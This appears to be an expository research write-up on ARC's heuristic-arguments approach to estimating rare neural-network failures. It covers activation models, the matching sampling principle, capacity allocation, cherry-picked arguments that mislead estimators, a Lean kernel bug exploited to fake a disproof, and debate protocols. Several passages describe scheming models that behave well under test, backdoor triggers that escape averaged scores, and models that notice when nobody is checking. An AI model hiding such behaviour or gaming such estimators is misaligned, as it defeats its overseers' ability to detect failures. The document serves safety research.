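For a real network, the generic argument might be an activation model, a probability distribution over the activations in each layer. Interpretability researchers usually fit such models to samples, which contain few or no examples of very rare behaviour. *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders* (Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, 2024) shows how to fit one without running any inputs through the network. This design takes the approach of *Estimating tail risk in neural networks*, which looks for ways to estimate the chance of a rare failure without finding an input that causes it.

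A variational autoencoder (VAE) models activations $x$ as generated from hidden features $z$. It has a prior $P(z)$ over the features, a decoder $P(x\mid z)$ that turns features into activations, and an encoder $Q(z\mid x)$ that estimates which features produced given activations. In this design, the features are independent, and the activations are a weighted sum of them plus Gaussian noise, similar to the sum of features Wu suggested.

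Suppose $P_1$ already models one layer, and the function $f$ computes the next. The ideal score for a model $P_2$ of the next layer is the cross-entropy $-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_1}[\log P_2(f(x))]$, the average surprise of the new activations to someone who believes $P_2$. That is too expensive to compute, because $P_2(f(x))$ sums over every combination of features. The search instead minimises an upper bound on it:

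$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_1}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(z\mid f(x))\,\|\,P_2(z)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(z\mid f(x))}\log P_2(f(x)\mid z)\Big].$$

The first term penalizes using features that the prior makes unlikely, and the second penalizes reconstructing the activations badly. The bound is exact when the encoder's predicted distribution of features given activations matches the true one.

Computing $L$ without samples requires a simple kind of layer,

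$$f(x)=Ax+w\,\psi(\langle Ax,u\rangle),$$

which is a linear map plus a nonlinear function $\psi$ applied in a single direction $u$. Each part of the loss then needs only a few linear readings of the activations at a time. Before the nonlinearity, every such reading is a sum of independent contributions, so a computer can find its distribution by combining the contributions one after another, a standard operation called convolution. The cost depends heavily on $t$, the number of parameters the encoder uses for each feature. With 1,000 features and 100 bins per reading, the central calculation takes about $10^7$ steps for $t=1$ and $10^{13}$ for $t=4$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

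The new layer's model has the same form as the old layer's, so the search can work forward to the output and get the failure probability from the last model. An activation model is a probability distribution, so it can't give a negative value for the average of a squared quantity, which truncated cumulants can do.

Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson also show that the usual loss for sparse autoencoders, which is common in interpretability research, is a special case of the VAE loss. Sparse autoencoders approximate each activation vector with a few features, and their loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths. Up to constants, this is the VAE loss when the encoder returns a single point, the decoder has Gaussian noise of variance $\rho$, the prior is exponential with rate $\mu$, and $\lambda=2\mu\rho$.

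The three describe the method's applicability as "fairly narrow". The method assumes that the inputs follow the model's form exactly. Any ordinary network can be built from layers with one nonlinear direction, but a layer of 256 neurons requires about 256 such layers. A network with four 256-neuron layers would need about a thousand VAEs in sequence, each fitted to the approximate output of the one before.

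The loss is also poorly suited to rare failures. If an event at the next layer has a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the model understates it by a factor of a million, the cross-entropy rises by only about $2\times10^{-11}$ bits. Predicting 51% for a common feature whose true probability is 50% raises it about 15 million times as much, so gradient descent will mostly correct errors on common features.

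### Doing at least as well as sampling

The matching sampling principle judges the estimate that an argument produces. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the computation whose average matters, for instance a network with weights $\theta$ followed by a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ means 10,000 runs. ARC's first version of the principle says that every architecture $M$ has an estimator $G_M$, and every $\theta$ an argument $\pi$, such that for all $\varepsilon>0$:

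- **Length:** $|\pi|\le O(|\theta|)$, so the argument is at most proportional to the size of the network.
- **Running time:** $G_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)$ takes $O(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$, as sampling does.
- **Squared error:** $\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
- **Method:** $G_M$ is mechanistic.

The limit on length is partly practical, since ARC wants to learn $\pi$ alongside $\theta$ with a similar amount of compute. ARC also thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more structure than its size.

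The argument should describe the circuit's structure and leave unexplained numbers for the estimator to compute. Take a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output appears to be 0.5 but is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance it is 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The argument should include the fact that only ten bits matter. It should leave out the 49%, because that number has no explanation and the estimator can compute it by running all 1,024 combinations. If the estimator has time to run only 512 of them, it uses 0.5 as the expected output for each of the rest. If the outputs behave like coin flips, its expected squared error is then about a quarter of the error from sampling 512 random inputs.

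But the first version of the principle has a trivial solution. If the true average is 0.0173, $\pi$ can be that number, and the estimator can output it. This solution is short, fast and exact, and only the undefined word "mechanistic" rules it out. Surprise accounting would count those digits against $\pi$, but the principle allows $\pi$ to be as long as the network.

ARC's repair gives the computation a second input, a context $c$. The argument has to be fixed first. Then $c$ is random, and the estimator, now $G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)$, must predict the average output in that context. The limits on length and running time stay the same, and the condition on squared error becomes

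$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

For example, $c$ might be the opening of a conversation and $x$ everything random that follows. With contexts of 100 bits, a table of answers would need about $10^{30}$ entries, but a network with a trillion parameters leaves room for only about $10^{12}$. ARC doesn't ask for accuracy in every context, because $c$ might encode a program for $M_\theta$ to run on $x$. The argument cannot depend on $c$, so the estimator would have to analyse even the worst possible program without an argument specific to it.

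The principle is only that a good argument exists, and ARC's "train and explain" version adds the search for it. Neither version requires the estimator to verify the argument. A training algorithm might try many random settings of the weights and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An argument-finder that observed this could report it, but could not give a short proof of it. ARC estimates that a version with verifiable arguments would have to give the estimator $|\theta|$ times as much time, which is not feasible for a large network.

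Accuracy relative to sampling has a serious gap as a score for rare failures. Suppose a network fails with a probability of $10^{-12}$ in every context. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of $10^{-24}$, while sampling with 10,000 runs has an expected squared error of $10^{-16}$, which is 100 million times larger. The constant 0 therefore meets the condition, and it does so for any budget up to about a trillion runs. ARC hopes that an estimator which matches sampling everywhere will do far better on networks with a lot of structure. That seems reasonable, but the condition doesn't require it, so a search rewarded only for meeting the condition earns no extra reward for finding the structure behind a rare failure.

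Another proposal from ARC returns to counting bits. $\pi$ is a shorter program that quickly rebuilds $\theta$. The estimator checks that it does, then treats the shorter program as if it had no structure left to find. ARC hopes that any structure capable of misleading the estimator would also allow a shorter description. This holds for the always-TRUE circuit, which takes 45 bits to write down, one for each of its 15 gates and one for each of the 30 connections that may carry a NOT. The pattern fixes 23 of those bits, leaving 22 to specify.

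The length of $\pi$ can't be the whole score, though, because a very short program may take too long to run. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed fully determine AlphaZero, a network that learned those games by playing itself, but computing the network from them means training it again. ARC tentatively proposes a sequence of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

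### Which facts need explaining

In its overview of the research, ARC expected that explaining everything a model does would be too hard, so it wanted a score that rewards an explanation's quality only where it matters for the behaviour in question, such as a possible catastrophe. ARC calls this problem capacity allocation. David Matolcsi, who worked on the VAE method and left ARC in January 2025, doubts that anyone can write such a score, and ARC recommends his critique to readers interested in the objections.

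Language models complete "Barack" with "Obama". The two words go together because of American history, not because of anything in the network, so an explanation of the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the data. But if a score makes it too easy to treat claims as brute facts, an explanation could do the same with "the model behaves well when asked to" and miss deception. The score would have to reward the search for breaking that claim into parts, for instance that the model wants power and that good behaviour during tests helps it get power.

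In Matolcsi's other example, the search should not look for a deeper explanation. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. By most measures, an explanation improves if it derives both facts from gravity. A search rewarded for that would use its compute to re-derive Newton's physics, which the network doesn't contain, and this could take arbitrarily more compute than training. So the score has to reward the search for finding a deeper explanation of the good behaviour, but not of the facts about apples and the Moon.

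One defence of ARC's plan is that gradient descent already determines which facts a network memorises and which it compresses into something more general, without anyone specifying the division. A loss for arguments that runs parallel to training might therefore settle the same questions. The objection is that training's preference for simple solutions doesn't rule out a scheming model, and an explanation has to expose the scheming even if doing so neither improves the model's predictions nor simplifies anything.

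ARC also considered working backwards from the catastrophe. Suppose a weaker, trusted model can recognise catastrophic actions if it has a long time to think. The search could treat the network and this slow detector as one computation and explain only why the combination so rarely reports a catastrophe. It could then ignore parts of the network that don't affect the detector. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for passing the catastrophe signal back through the detector.

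In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that the plan had changed and probably no longer needs capacity allocation. The plan now uses a family of estimators $G_m(X\mid\pi)$, where $m$ is the computing budget. A single $\pi$, about as long as the network, should describe all the structure the network has learned and help answer typical questions about the network, so the search no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain. Unstructured detail stays out of $\pi$, and the estimator accounts for more of it as $m$ grows, just as it ran the 1,024 cases in the circuit with ten relevant bits.

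This is a fairly good answer to the example of the apples and the Moon. If the network never connected them, the connection is not part of its learned structure, and $\pi$ can leave it out. However, the task becomes much harder, since the search must now explain everything the network has learned. The reply concedes that this makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious.

The score does little to reveal hidden deception, however, because it averages over random questions. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a particular 60-bit trigger appears in the context. A random context contains the trigger about once in $10^{18}$ draws, so an argument that omits it scores almost as well as the complete account intended in the reply, which would include it. According to the reply, a question that takes $n$ bits to single out may need $n$ extra bits of advice. Sixty bits is very little to add to an argument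 with a trillion parameters, but someone still has to know which sixty. Matolcsi's doubt about the score therefore applies even after the change of plan.

### Facts learned from data

The reply also narrows what may count as an empirical regularity. ARC's earlier list of problems gave the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess as a possible example. This pattern emerges from exact rules but might have no explanation beyond itself. ARC now thinks that everything inside a purely formal system should have an explanation. An estimator should be able to predict how much a model's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen more accurately than by playing out the same number of games. ARC now accepts unexplained facts only about data from an unknown source.

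Such data has to be sampled, because analysing a network cannot reveal how often people ask for help with homework. ARC argues that this is safe because gradient descent has optimised the network's weights to look good, and possibly to fool people, while nobody has optimised nature that way. The estimator can therefore learn the distribution of inputs from samples and still analyse the network mechanistically. The argument would not hold for deliberately poisoned data.

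In ARC's simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator estimates the mean from the samples and then calculates the average output. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and a failure occurs when the input exceeds 4, which happens about once in 31,600 draws. With 10,000 samples, counting failures will usually give zero, while estimating the mean first gives the failure rate to within about 4%. But this accuracy depends on the inputs following a bell curve, and 10,000 samples provide little evidence about the distribution beyond 4. If large inputs are more common than the curve implies, the estimate will be too low, however well the estimator models the network.

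Real data also requires choosing which facts to learn. The reply proposes the simplest facts from which the network's performance follows. That "Obama" often follows "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up very few parameters. "This network behaves well whenever asked" is about as complicated as the network itself, so a learner biased toward simple facts should not adopt it. The facts would also cover outside tools, such as that a calculator returns correct answers. To learn these facts, ARC would train a model of the environment to predict whatever affects the network's loss, on the assumption that this captures at least everything the network could have learned.

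According to the reply, the problem of capacity allocation returns when deciding what to model about the data. Missing something the network has learned, such as a subtle sign that nobody is checking the output, is more serious than modeling something it hasn't, because the estimate of failure can then be far too low. Including a theory of gravity when the network has only learned separate facts about apples and the Moon just wastes some computation. ARC's researchers have spent very little time on the details, and they want to explain networks in purely computational settings first. That order makes sense as research, but another ARC researcher conceded in the discussion of Matolcsi's critique that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

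## Why selected arguments can mislead an estimator but not a proof checker

An argument-finder keeps some arguments and discards others, whatever score it improves. This selection does no harm in formal proof, because a sound checker accepts only true conclusions. Mathematicians relied on that in 2026 when they accepted AI-written proofs that nobody had read in full. A heuristic estimator, however, can give a badly wrong estimate even if every argument it receives is correct, when those arguments were chosen because they move the estimate in a particular direction.

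### Proofs that need no trusted author

Alpöge's AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous example. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But after a day of checking, the Lean community expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At about the same time, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

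It doesn't matter who wrote a Lean proof, because a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel is correct and accepts the last step, the theorem is true, even if an AI threw away a million failed attempts before one passed or was trying to fool its readers. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the code and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

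People still have to trust the formal statement and the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and any $n\ge3$. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample. No proof of this false statement would compile, but a proof of a true statement weaker than the intended theorem can. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, and the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary.

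Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that authors can even redefine the natural numbers or addition, and then prove something that only looks like a famous theorem. This was less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.

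A proof checker can also be misled if it has a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI assistance, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick three days later to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

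The bug could be exploited even against comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a correct kernel among its assumptions. A second checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but according to Lean's release notes (2026), it had a different one, and Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded once AI models had become good at finding such bugs. They encouraged people to write more checkers, 36 of which now run side by side, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof of its correctness. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

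### Bounds that gradient descent can tune

An optimiser can also adjust a sound argument without making it unsound. Neural-network verifiers, for example, prove that a network's output stays above or below some value for every input in a given range. Handling every ReLU exactly would take too long, so they replace each one with straight lines. If a ReLU's input $z$ can be negative or positive, every line $\alpha z$ with a slope between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The verifier α-CROWN (Xu et al., 2021) gives each such neuron its own slope and uses gradient descent to find the slopes that give the tightest bound.

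Take $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x/2$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Its lowest value is 0. Replacing the ReLU with $\alpha x$ gives

$$f(x)\;\ge\;\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)x\;\ge\;-\left|\alpha-\tfrac12\right|.$$

A slope of 0 therefore proves that $f$ never falls below $-0.5$, a slope of 0.8 proves that it never falls below $-0.3$, and a slope of 0.5 gives the exact answer, 0. If gradient descent stops early or moves in the wrong direction, the resulting bound is looser but still true.

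In a deep network the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces one layer's ReLUs with lines, rewrites the bound in terms of the layer before, and repeats. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) derives a valid bound for every choice of slopes and then takes the highest, which is safe because the highest of several true lower bounds is itself a true lower bound. Taking the highest of several estimates can mislead, because if each has some error, the highest is likely to be an overestimate.

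The slopes have to stay between 0 and 1, though. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1.5x$ on the same range, the lowest value is $-0.5$, but a slope of 1.5 would give a false lower bound of 0. After each gradient step, the algorithm in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) moves any slope outside the permitted range to the nearest endpoint. The format of the argument guarantees the bound, so the search doesn't have to be trustworthy, and developers can even train a network against such a bound.

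Each attempt takes little computation, since computing one bound takes about as long as one backward pass in training, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). But if the best bound is still too loose to settle the question, α-CROWN returns "Unknown", according to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025). An extension, β-CROWN, can then split the problem into cases, for instance by whether a neuron's input is positive or negative, and bound each case separately.

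### Short proofs and loose bounds

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much requiring soundness reduces precision. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers then devised 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy. Each strategy consists of a program that computes the bound from the model's weights and a proof that, for any weights, the bound never exceeds the model's true accuracy.

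The shorter strategies use what the researchers had learned about the models. A model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to, and the order of the four numbers hardly matters. The program takes the worst case for whatever this account leaves out. If the account fits a particular model badly, the guaranteed accuracy drops, but the guarantee still holds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade explanations from any source.

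| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, minimising parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first strategy tries all 16.8 million inputs. The cubic strategy tries only inputs with at most three different numbers, because correct answers on certain of these inputs guarantee correct answers on the rest. Sub-cubic strategies are too short to check even these inputs one by one, so they must bound different parts of the model separately.

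Bounding parts of a model separately can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose that $y$ ranges from 0 to 10, and that one part contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$. The total is always 0, but the parts' lowest values are 0 and $-10$, so a proof that treats them separately guarantees only that the total is at least $-10$. Gross and colleagues partly avoided this by moving what depends on $y$ into one part before minimising. That rearrangement accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

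These losses can build up. In the trained models, the matrix that governs attention consists almost entirely of one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. This matrix is a product of several smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting accuracy guarantee useless.

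ARC concludes that proof won't work for large networks. A proof has to bound every interaction between a network's parts, including incidental ones, and it is usually very hard to show that no hidden structure exists. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is the obvious guess. ARC's heuristic argument for the same small transformers roughly follows the cubic proof, but it approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

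### Correct arguments that give a wrong estimate

The source of an argument matters once an estimator approximates errors. Christiano and colleagues start with three unknown numbers $A$, $B$ and $C$, each $+1$ or $-1$. With no information, the estimate of $A+B+C$ is 0. A proof that $A=1$ raises it to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so a correct argument has moved the estimate further from the true value.

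That can happen by bad luck, but selection makes it systematic. If the argument-finder picked $A$ before computing its value, 1 is the right expected value for the sum. Suppose instead that it computed all three numbers and reported one of the positive ones at random. At least one number is then positive, which leaves seven equally likely combinations. One has a sum of 3, three have a sum of 1 and three have a sum of $-1$, so the right expected value is 3/7. The estimator receives the same proof that $A=1$ in both cases. A rule that uses only the argument can't return both 1 and 3/7, so it must be wrong in at least one case.

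The error grows with more terms. Let $X$ be the sum of 10,000 terms, each $+1$ or $-1$, with no apparent reason to expect one sign over the other. The initial estimate is 0 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$, so the true sum is probably within 200 of 0. An argument-finder computes terms one at a time and submits only those that equal $+1$. After computing about 2,000 terms, it has 1,000 to submit, and submitting them moves the estimate to $+1{,}000$, ten standard deviations from the initial estimate.

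Each of the 1,000 arguments is a correct calculation, but the estimator is wrong about the other 9,000 terms. It still estimates their sum as 0, but the argument-finder has removed 1,000 positive terms from the pool, so the rest add up to about $-1{,}000$ on average. The expected squared error is 10,000 with no arguments and 1,010,000 with the selected ones. It would have been 9,000 with 1,000 terms chosen in advance, and about 8,000 with everything the argument-finder had computed.

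The same 1,000 terms cannot mislead a proof checker. They prove that $X$ lies between $-8{,}000$, if all the other terms are negative, and $10{,}000$, if they are all positive. This bound holds however the terms were chosen, but it is nearly useless. To give a more informative answer, the estimator has to guess about the terms it was not given, and the argument-finder can exploit that guess.

Selection works just as well on arguments about structure. Sparse covariance propagation, for example, treats every covariance missing from the argument's list as zero. Take ten variables with variance 1. Of their 45 pairs, 23 have a covariance of $+0.1$ and 22 have a covariance of $-0.1$. The variance of their sum is

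$$10+2\,(23\times0.1-22\times0.1)=10.2.$$

Listing only the positive pairs gives an estimate of $10+4.6=14.6$, and listing only the negative pairs gives $10-4.4=5.6$. An empty list gives 10, which is much closer to the truth than either. The estimator calculates every listed covariance correctly, so checking the entries one by one would reveal no errors.

An error like this matters most for rare events. Suppose the variables are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, and a system fails whenever their sum exceeds 12. With the true variance, the system fails about once in 12,000 draws, but a variance of 5.6 gives an estimate of about once in five million, which is more than 400 times too low. Rewarding a search for a low estimate of failure is enough to produce that list, without any intent to deceive.

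### When more arguments never settle the estimate

In the sum of 10,000 terms, additional arguments outweigh a bad selection only very late. The argument-finder can keep submitting positive terms until the estimate reaches about $+5{,}000$, and the estimate recovers only as the negative terms come in. According to Christiano and colleagues, if a sum of $n$ terms has standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the estimate can have an error on the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ until the estimator has seen a large fraction of the terms. Here $\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt n$ are both 100, which gives 10,000, the same order of magnitude as the error of 5,000.

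With infinitely many terms, the estimate may never settle. Christiano and colleagues consider the sum

$$S=\sum_{x=1}^{\infty}\frac{f(x)}{x^{2/3}},$$

where each $f(x)$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with no pattern. The variances of the terms add up to about 3.6, so $S$ is almost certainly finite, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. The positive terms on their own add up to infinity, however, and the negative ones to minus infinity. However many terms the estimator has already seen, further positive terms can push its estimate as high as anyone likes.

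Christiano and colleagues then show that a proven bound doesn't solve the problem. They define a quantity $X$ that equals $S$ when $S$ is between $-1$ and 1, and the nearer of those limits otherwise, so $X$ always lies between $-1$ and 1. Suppose the argument-finder submits negative terms until they add up to $-100$, which takes about 150,000 terms, all from among the first 300,000 in the series. The unseen terms have a standard deviation of at most 1.9, so they will almost certainly not bring the total back above $-1$, and the estimate of $X$ is close to $-1$. The argument-finder can then submit positive terms from among the first 2.4 million to bring the total to $+100$ and the estimate close to $+1$. It never runs out of terms of either sign, so it can keep moving the estimate between these extremes even though $X$ is fixed.

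The bound limits the estimate's error to at most 2 at any moment, but it doesn't give a point after which the estimate is reliable. Christiano and colleagues also show that letting two sides argue for opposite conclusions doesn't guarantee such a point either.

### Which quantities are at risk

Christiano and colleagues think the problem may be confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. Their infinite examples all converge only because positive and negative terms cancel. If the terms shrink fast enough, the series converges without cancellation. For example, if $x^2$ replaces $x^{2/3}$ in the series, the absolute values of the terms add up to about 1.64, and those after the first 100 terms contribute less than 0.01. An argument-finder can still mislead the estimator at first by leaving out negative terms, but once someone has submitted the first 100 terms, choosing which later terms to submit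 can't move the estimate by more than 0.01.

What they want from an estimator is the same kind of stability. For a quantity $X$ with a convincing informal estimate $\mu$, there should be an argument $\pi$ that holds the estimate near $\mu$ whatever else anyone submits:

$$\exists\,\pi\ \ \forall\,\{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n\}\ni\pi:\quad G(X\mid\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_n)\approx\mu.$$

For twin primes, the usual half-page argument should play this role, because any argument that substantially changed its estimate for large $N$ would contradict a widely believed conjecture. How much further arguments may shift the estimate depends on the question. For the probability that SHA-256 outputs all zeros, arguments that shift the estimate by around $2^{-256}$ are easy to find, but one that shifted it by $2^{-128}$ would be a major discovery in cryptography.

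So far, Christiano and colleagues have only conjectured, from the examples they tried, that badly behaved quantities are the only ones that cause trouble. They suspect that a condition similar to absolute integrability, under which a quantity stays finite even without cancellation, would guarantee that estimates settle. But they don't know how to define such a condition for heuristic estimators, and they call it disappointing that a provable bound is not enough. They write that if a subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

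It is also unclear whether estimates for neural networks settle before most of the computation is done. An estimate of a sum of 10,000 signs does not, and many quantities inside a network have a similar form. A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of positive and negative contributions, which may largely cancel. An argument that covered nearly all of them would leave little room for misleading selection, but a heuristic argument is useful only when it can leave most of them out.

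### Selection and flaws in the estimator

Sparse covariance propagation can also go wrong in a way that a better algorithm could prevent. It gives a negative variance for $X-2Y+Z$ because of a fault in how it fills gaps in the argument's list. That fault resembles the bug that Kumar exploited in Lean's kernel. In both cases the program accepts something that its own rules should exclude, and its developers can repair it. Once they have repaired the kernel, it no longer matters how anyone selects proofs, but cherry-picked arguments can still mislead a repaired estimator.

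Filling gaps with the highest-entropy guess fixes the three-variable case, but it can make cherry-picking worse. Suppose the argument lists only the positive covariances of the ten variables. Two variables that both rise and fall with a third probably rise and fall together, so the estimator fills in the missing entries with zero or slightly positive values. This raises the estimate above 14.6, further from the true value of 10.2, because the missing entries are actually all $-0.1$.

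A flawed estimator can return a wrong answer that looks plausible. In the three-variable case, with the two covariances of 0.9 listed and the third set to zero, the unrepaired estimator returns a variance of 2 for $X+Z$. But the missing covariance is at least 0.62, so the true variance is at least 3.24. A program could catch the mistake by checking the whole table of covariances, since no three variables with variance 1 can have covariances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.

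The ten-variable lists always pass that test, whichever pairs the argument-finder includes. Each variable has nine covariances of at most 0.1 in size, so their sizes add up to no more than 0.9, which is less than the variable's variance of 1. When that holds for every variable in a table, some set of variables could have those variances and covariances. An estimate of 5.6 would be exactly right for ten variables whose only nonzero covariances were the 22 on the list.

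## Guarding against selected arguments

Checking each argument in a one-sided list can't show that the list is one-sided, so a guard has to change the search that produces the list or the way the estimator interprets what the search submits.

### Two finders with opposite aims

One idea is to have two argument-finders take turns, one searching for arguments that raise the estimate and the other for arguments that lower it. This works for a sum of 10,000 terms that are each +1 or −1. Each finder follows the other's term with one of the opposite sign, so the estimate stays near 0, as it should.

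Christiano and colleagues show that this success depends on the two sides having equally strong arguments. Suppose each term is instead +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average term is still 0, but when one side submits a +2, the other can only answer with a −1, so each exchange raises the estimate by 1. About 3,333 of the 10,000 terms are +2, so the estimate reaches about +3,333 by the time the +2s run out, while the true sum has a standard deviation of only 141. The estimate comes back down as the other side submits its remaining −1s, but once it has submitted them all, the two finders have computed every term.

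The original example is an infinite sum, where the estimate never comes back down. If the term in position $x$ has weight $1/x^{2/3}$, the true sum has a standard deviation of about 2.7, yet after a million exchanges the estimate is about +59 and still rising. A referee could correct for this by discounting the +2s, but only if it knew the probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities inside a trained network.

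### A prover and a learned estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between two AI models, Alice and Bob, with different jobs. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for their answers. Alice then says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right, and picks one subclaim on which to repeat the process. A human judges the last step. Alice is rewarded for correctly saying whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low. Her only other reward is a small one at the start for agreeing with Bob's first estimate.

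The protocol targets a trick called obfuscation. Suppose Alice claims that a product of two huge primes has no factors, and splits the range of possible factors into $q$ intervals. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so some interval contains a factor, but neither model can find which one. Alice could win this way in earlier forms of debate. Here Bob gives each interval a $1/q$ probability of containing the factor, and Alice can't reliably improve on that.

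The protocol also avoids the drift to +3,333, because it doesn't add up the terms that Alice chose to show. Bob must give probabilities for all the subclaims, and the theorem allows Bob to use Alice's own computations, so Alice gains little from knowing which terms are +2.

The guarantee for honest provers requires stability. A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most do. Her claim is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, are wrong. If each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4, then in the worst case her claim is wrong every time, so $\rho=4$.

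A sum whose terms nearly cancel has no such margin. Alice could state its exact total, split that into the totals of two halves, and keep halving for 14 levels until only single terms remain. Each claim depends on both of its halves being right, so $\rho=2$. The theorem then guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of only $1/2^{15}$, or about one in 33,000. Bob's errors must be smaller than that, and Bob's computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. This multiplies the computation by about a billion, whereas adding up the 10,000 terms directly would take far less.

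Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving only when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$. But $q$ must stay small too, because Bob's computation also grows as $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

If no stable split exists, an honest Bob still beats false claims on average, but true claims that depend on a delicate balance also lose. The 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the original definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

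The hybrid design's larger drawback is that Bob is a trained model, so nobody can read Bob's rule the way they can read a hand-written estimator's. The theorem establishes that a suitable Bob exists and that honest answers win in equilibrium, but developers would still have to find out whether their training reaches that equilibrium.

### Allowing for how the search chose

A juror listening to a prosecutor takes into account that the prosecutor chose the evidence. An estimator could in principle do the same. In the example of three unknown signs, the right estimate of the sum given a proof that $A=1$ is 1 or 3/7, depending on how the argument-finder chose the proof. If the finder instead computes all three signs and reports every positive one, and it reports only $A$, then $B$ and $C$ are both −1 and the sum is exactly −1.

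Christiano and colleagues conclude that a robust estimate would need reasonable beliefs about the process that selected the arguments. For instance, if a search submitted the argument that raises the estimate most, its failure to find a stronger one is evidence too. They add that a heuristic estimator that makes no assumptions about selection can't take this evidence into account.

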